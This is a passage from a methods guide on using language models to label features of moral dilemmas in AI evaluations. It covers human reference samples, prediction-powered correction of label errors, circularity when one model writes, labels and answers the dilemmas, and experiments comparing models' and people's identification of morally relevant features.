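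The next step is a pilot, in which at least two people independently label perhaps 30 dilemmas, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules. The pilot can also help decide how many levels to use. In MORALMOMENTS, people labelling how certain forum comments sounded agreed better on a four-point scale than on a five-point one (0.69 against 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa). The pilot also sets a realistic target for the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises choosing this target in advance and not expecting near-perfect labels from a model if people agree only moderately.

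People then label a larger sample as the reference. Estimating a recall of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 dilemmas that have the level being measured. If only 5% of the set is reversible, a simple random sample would need 1,200 dilemmas to include 60 reversible ones. The researcher can instead get rough labels from the model first and sample more heavily from the dilemmas labelled reversible. The sample must also include some dilemmas with the common label, because the model may have mislabelled some reversible ones. The researcher should record each dilemma's chance of selection, because the sample must be weighted to estimate how common each level is.

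Before the model labels the full set, its instructions need testing too. In an example by Fang and colleagues, a model rated students' study goals for specificity on a scale from 0 to 2. It matched the experts on three of ten conversations and was one point too high on the other seven. Its written reasons showed that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and practical. Fang and colleagues revised the instructions, and alpha eventually rose from 0.22 to 0.89.

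Repeated revision can produce instructions that suit only the examples used to write them. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the human-labelled texts into three parts. The researcher uses 10–20% to improve the instructions, 40–60% to choose between finished versions, and the remaining 20–30% only once, to measure the final accuracy. If the researcher also uses the last part to revise or choose the instructions, the reported accuracy will be too high. For example, if five versions are each correct 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the best score among them on a test of 50 texts will average about 87%, by luck.

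After labelling the full set, the researcher checks the agreement for each level and reads the disagreements, some of which will be human errors. If a level is still unreliable, the researcher can clarify its definition or merge it with another, and then has to relabel the whole set and test the new labels on texts not used in the revision.

For a small set, using a model and checking its labels may be more work than labelling everything by hand. The three people who read 50 MORALMOMENTS posts for the check could have read all 135. A model is more useful for sets with thousands of dilemmas, or for repeatedly checking new stories as another model writes them.

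### How wrong labels bias an effect

Random errors usually make an effect look smaller, as in the calculation for OffTheRails. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, random errors in a predictor reduced its estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29. Adding one point to every score made the scores misleading but did not change the slope.

If 44% of the MORALMOMENTS posts labelled vulnerable have nobody vulnerable in them, and the other posts are labelled correctly, comparing posts with and without the label will show only about 56% of the true difference, assuming the errors are unrelated to how people respond. The researchers found little connection between vulnerability and whether participants changed their judgments, but labels this inaccurate would have hidden almost half of any effect.

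Errors that depend on another feature are worse because they can make a feature appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a set has 50 dilemmas for each combination of relationship (relative or stranger) and stakes (high or low). The tested model breaks a rule in 70% of the high-stakes dilemmas and 10% of the low-stakes ones, whether a relative or a stranger would suffer. The labeller tends to rate family matters as serious, so it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 low-stakes dilemmas about relatives as high-stakes.

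Among the dilemmas now labelled high-stakes, the model breaks the rule for strangers 70% of the time and for relatives (50 × 70 + 20 × 10)/70 = 53% of the time. An evaluator would report a 17-point bias against relatives that does not exist, even though the stakes labels are 90% accurate and have a kappa of 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. The evaluator would find the problem only by checking the accuracy of the stakes labels separately for relatives and strangers.

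*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured a false positive rate of 30–38% in regressions that used uncorrected model labels, although the significance tests were supposed to limit it to 5%.

### Correcting the errors with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines many model labels with a smaller number of human ones. For estimating how common a level is in a set, one version of the formula is

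estimate = h + λ(m_set − m_sample)

where h is the share of the human-labelled sample to which people gave the label, m_sample is the share of the same sample to which the model gave it, and m_set is the model's share in the whole set. The number λ controls how much the model's labels count.

The model labelled 46% of the posts in MORALMOMENTS as having a vulnerable person, and about 54% of the 50 posts that people checked. People gave that label to about 30% of the same 50 posts. With λ = 1, the estimate for the whole set is 30 + (46 − 54) = 22%, which equals the model's 46% minus the 24 points by which its figure exceeded people's in the sample.

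The correction works because the sample is random. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the model's averages in the sample and in the larger pool estimate the same quantity, so subtracting one from the other cancels the model's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) adds that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

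Here the best λ is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 26%. Its 95% margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 10 points for the 50 human labels alone. The model's labels add only a little precision because so many of them are wrong. But even the upper end of the range is well below the published 46%, which is probably much too high if the human majority is right.

Correcting the effect of a feature takes more care, because the labelling errors are then in the predictor rather than the outcome. Of the packages Fang and colleagues list, the usual one for prediction-powered inference corrects only outcomes, so it would suit a study in which a model had labelled people's answers. Two others also correct predictors, so they would suit a study of model-labelled features. One of these uses design-based supervised learning, which accounts for each text's known chance of entering the human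 sample and so gives another reason to record those chances.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, design-based supervised learning greatly reduced the number of false effects, and another correction brought their rate down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, however, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed effects. A team that can label 1,000 dilemmas by hand may therefore gain little from adding a model's labels.

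Keeping the model's uncertainty can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues that researchers lose information when they keep only the most likely label and discard the probabilities. For example, if two of three runs label a dilemma "irreversible", a researcher could record two thirds instead of "irreversible". This would change little in MORALMOMENTS, where nearly all the vulnerability labels were unanimous, including many that people rejected.

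### When one model writes, labels and takes the test

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write more than 2,500 dilemmas. Each has six options, one for each foundation in a version of moral foundations theory that includes liberty. GPT-4o then scored the dilemmas on 20 questions, such as whether all the options were equally compelling. The researchers kept 1,079 with high scores and a balanced mix of foundations, and gave them to several models, including GPT-4o.

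The paper acknowledges that using GPT-4o as both writer and annotator may introduce its biases and limit outside validation, and suggests adding more human labels or using other models. One author graded 10% of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o more than 92% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it may mean little if nearly all the dilemmas passed nearly all the questions.

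When the same model writes and labels the stories, its mistakes can go unnoticed. A model that cannot reliably distinguish a means from a side effect may write a side effect when asked for a means, then label the story as correct. GPT-4 had trouble with this distinction when it wrote the OffTheRails stories, and human checks revealed the problem.

When the same model labels the dilemmas and answers them, it can look more sensitive to a feature than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 60% of the dilemmas it labels reversible and 20% of those it labels permanent, a difference of 40 points. Suppose also that it mislabels a fifth of the truly reversible cases and a fifth of the truly permanent ones, perhaps because it treats losses such as a frozen bank account as permanent. With correct labels, it breaks the rule in 52% of the reversible cases and 28% of the permanent ones, a difference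 of only 24 points. The 40-point difference measures how the model responds to its own reading of the situation rather than to the situation itself.

The results of Jotautaitė and colleagues are open to a similar doubt. GPT-4o gave the most consistent answers when they changed the number of options, which may be a real strength or may be because it had written the options. When all six options were available, every model, including those from other companies, chose care and fairness most often and seldom chose sanctity or loyalty. A preference for its own writing cannot explain why other companies' models made similar choices. But GPT-4o may have written weaker options for sanctity and loyalty, which would have made every model less likely to choose them. Jotautaitė and colleagues say that some foundations, including sanctity, were harder to represent well.

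Using a different model to label the dilemmas removes the most direct form of circularity, but models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes. Human labels on a random sample are a better safeguard because they can reveal errors that all the models make. Circularity is less of a problem for MORALMOMENTS because people wrote and judged its dilemmas.

### Finding features without a list

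A labeller with a codebook only has to decide which level of a named feature applies. Kilov and colleagues tested a harder task, in which models had to find the morally relevant features themselves. Six models and a group of ordinary people read the same cases and listed the features that mattered. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one in each.

The first experiment used 12 plain cases from published collections. The second used 12 new cases based on unpublished accounts, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. The researchers calculated each model's score relative to the human answers. The table shows these scores as the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's list to the human one.

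| Model | Plain cases | Cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four of the six models did better than people on the plain cases. None did better on the cluttered cases, and three did worse. The differences are modest, and all six models are now old. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers picked the best of four to six for each plain case and used a similar selection for the cluttered cases.

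The experiments do not prove that clutter caused the decline, because the cluttered cases were also new, while the plain ones were published and may have been in the models' training data. Testing each new case in both a plain and a cluttered version could have separated the two explanations. GPT-4o lost its lead over people but did not fall significantly behind them, perhaps partly because it had rewritten the accounts for the second experiment.

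The assessors' preferences are also a noisy measure. On average, 72% of those who compared the same two answers to a plain case sided with the majority, but with 8 to 12 assessors per comparison, random choices would produce a majority of 61% to 64% on average. Professional philosophers' answers to the cluttered cases did no better than ordinary people's. Either philosophers have no special skill at this task or the assessors could not recognise it, so the result doesn't settle whether expert labels, such as those MoCa took from earlier papers, are more accurate than other people's.

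*A Scalable Approach* reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models, but only about the stability of their lists. Both results are indirect evidence about labelling with a codebook, and are more useful for deciding what the codebook should include. During the pilot, people and models could each list what matters in a few dozen dilemmas before seeing the eight features. If several mention a promise, for example, the codebook needs a label for promises.
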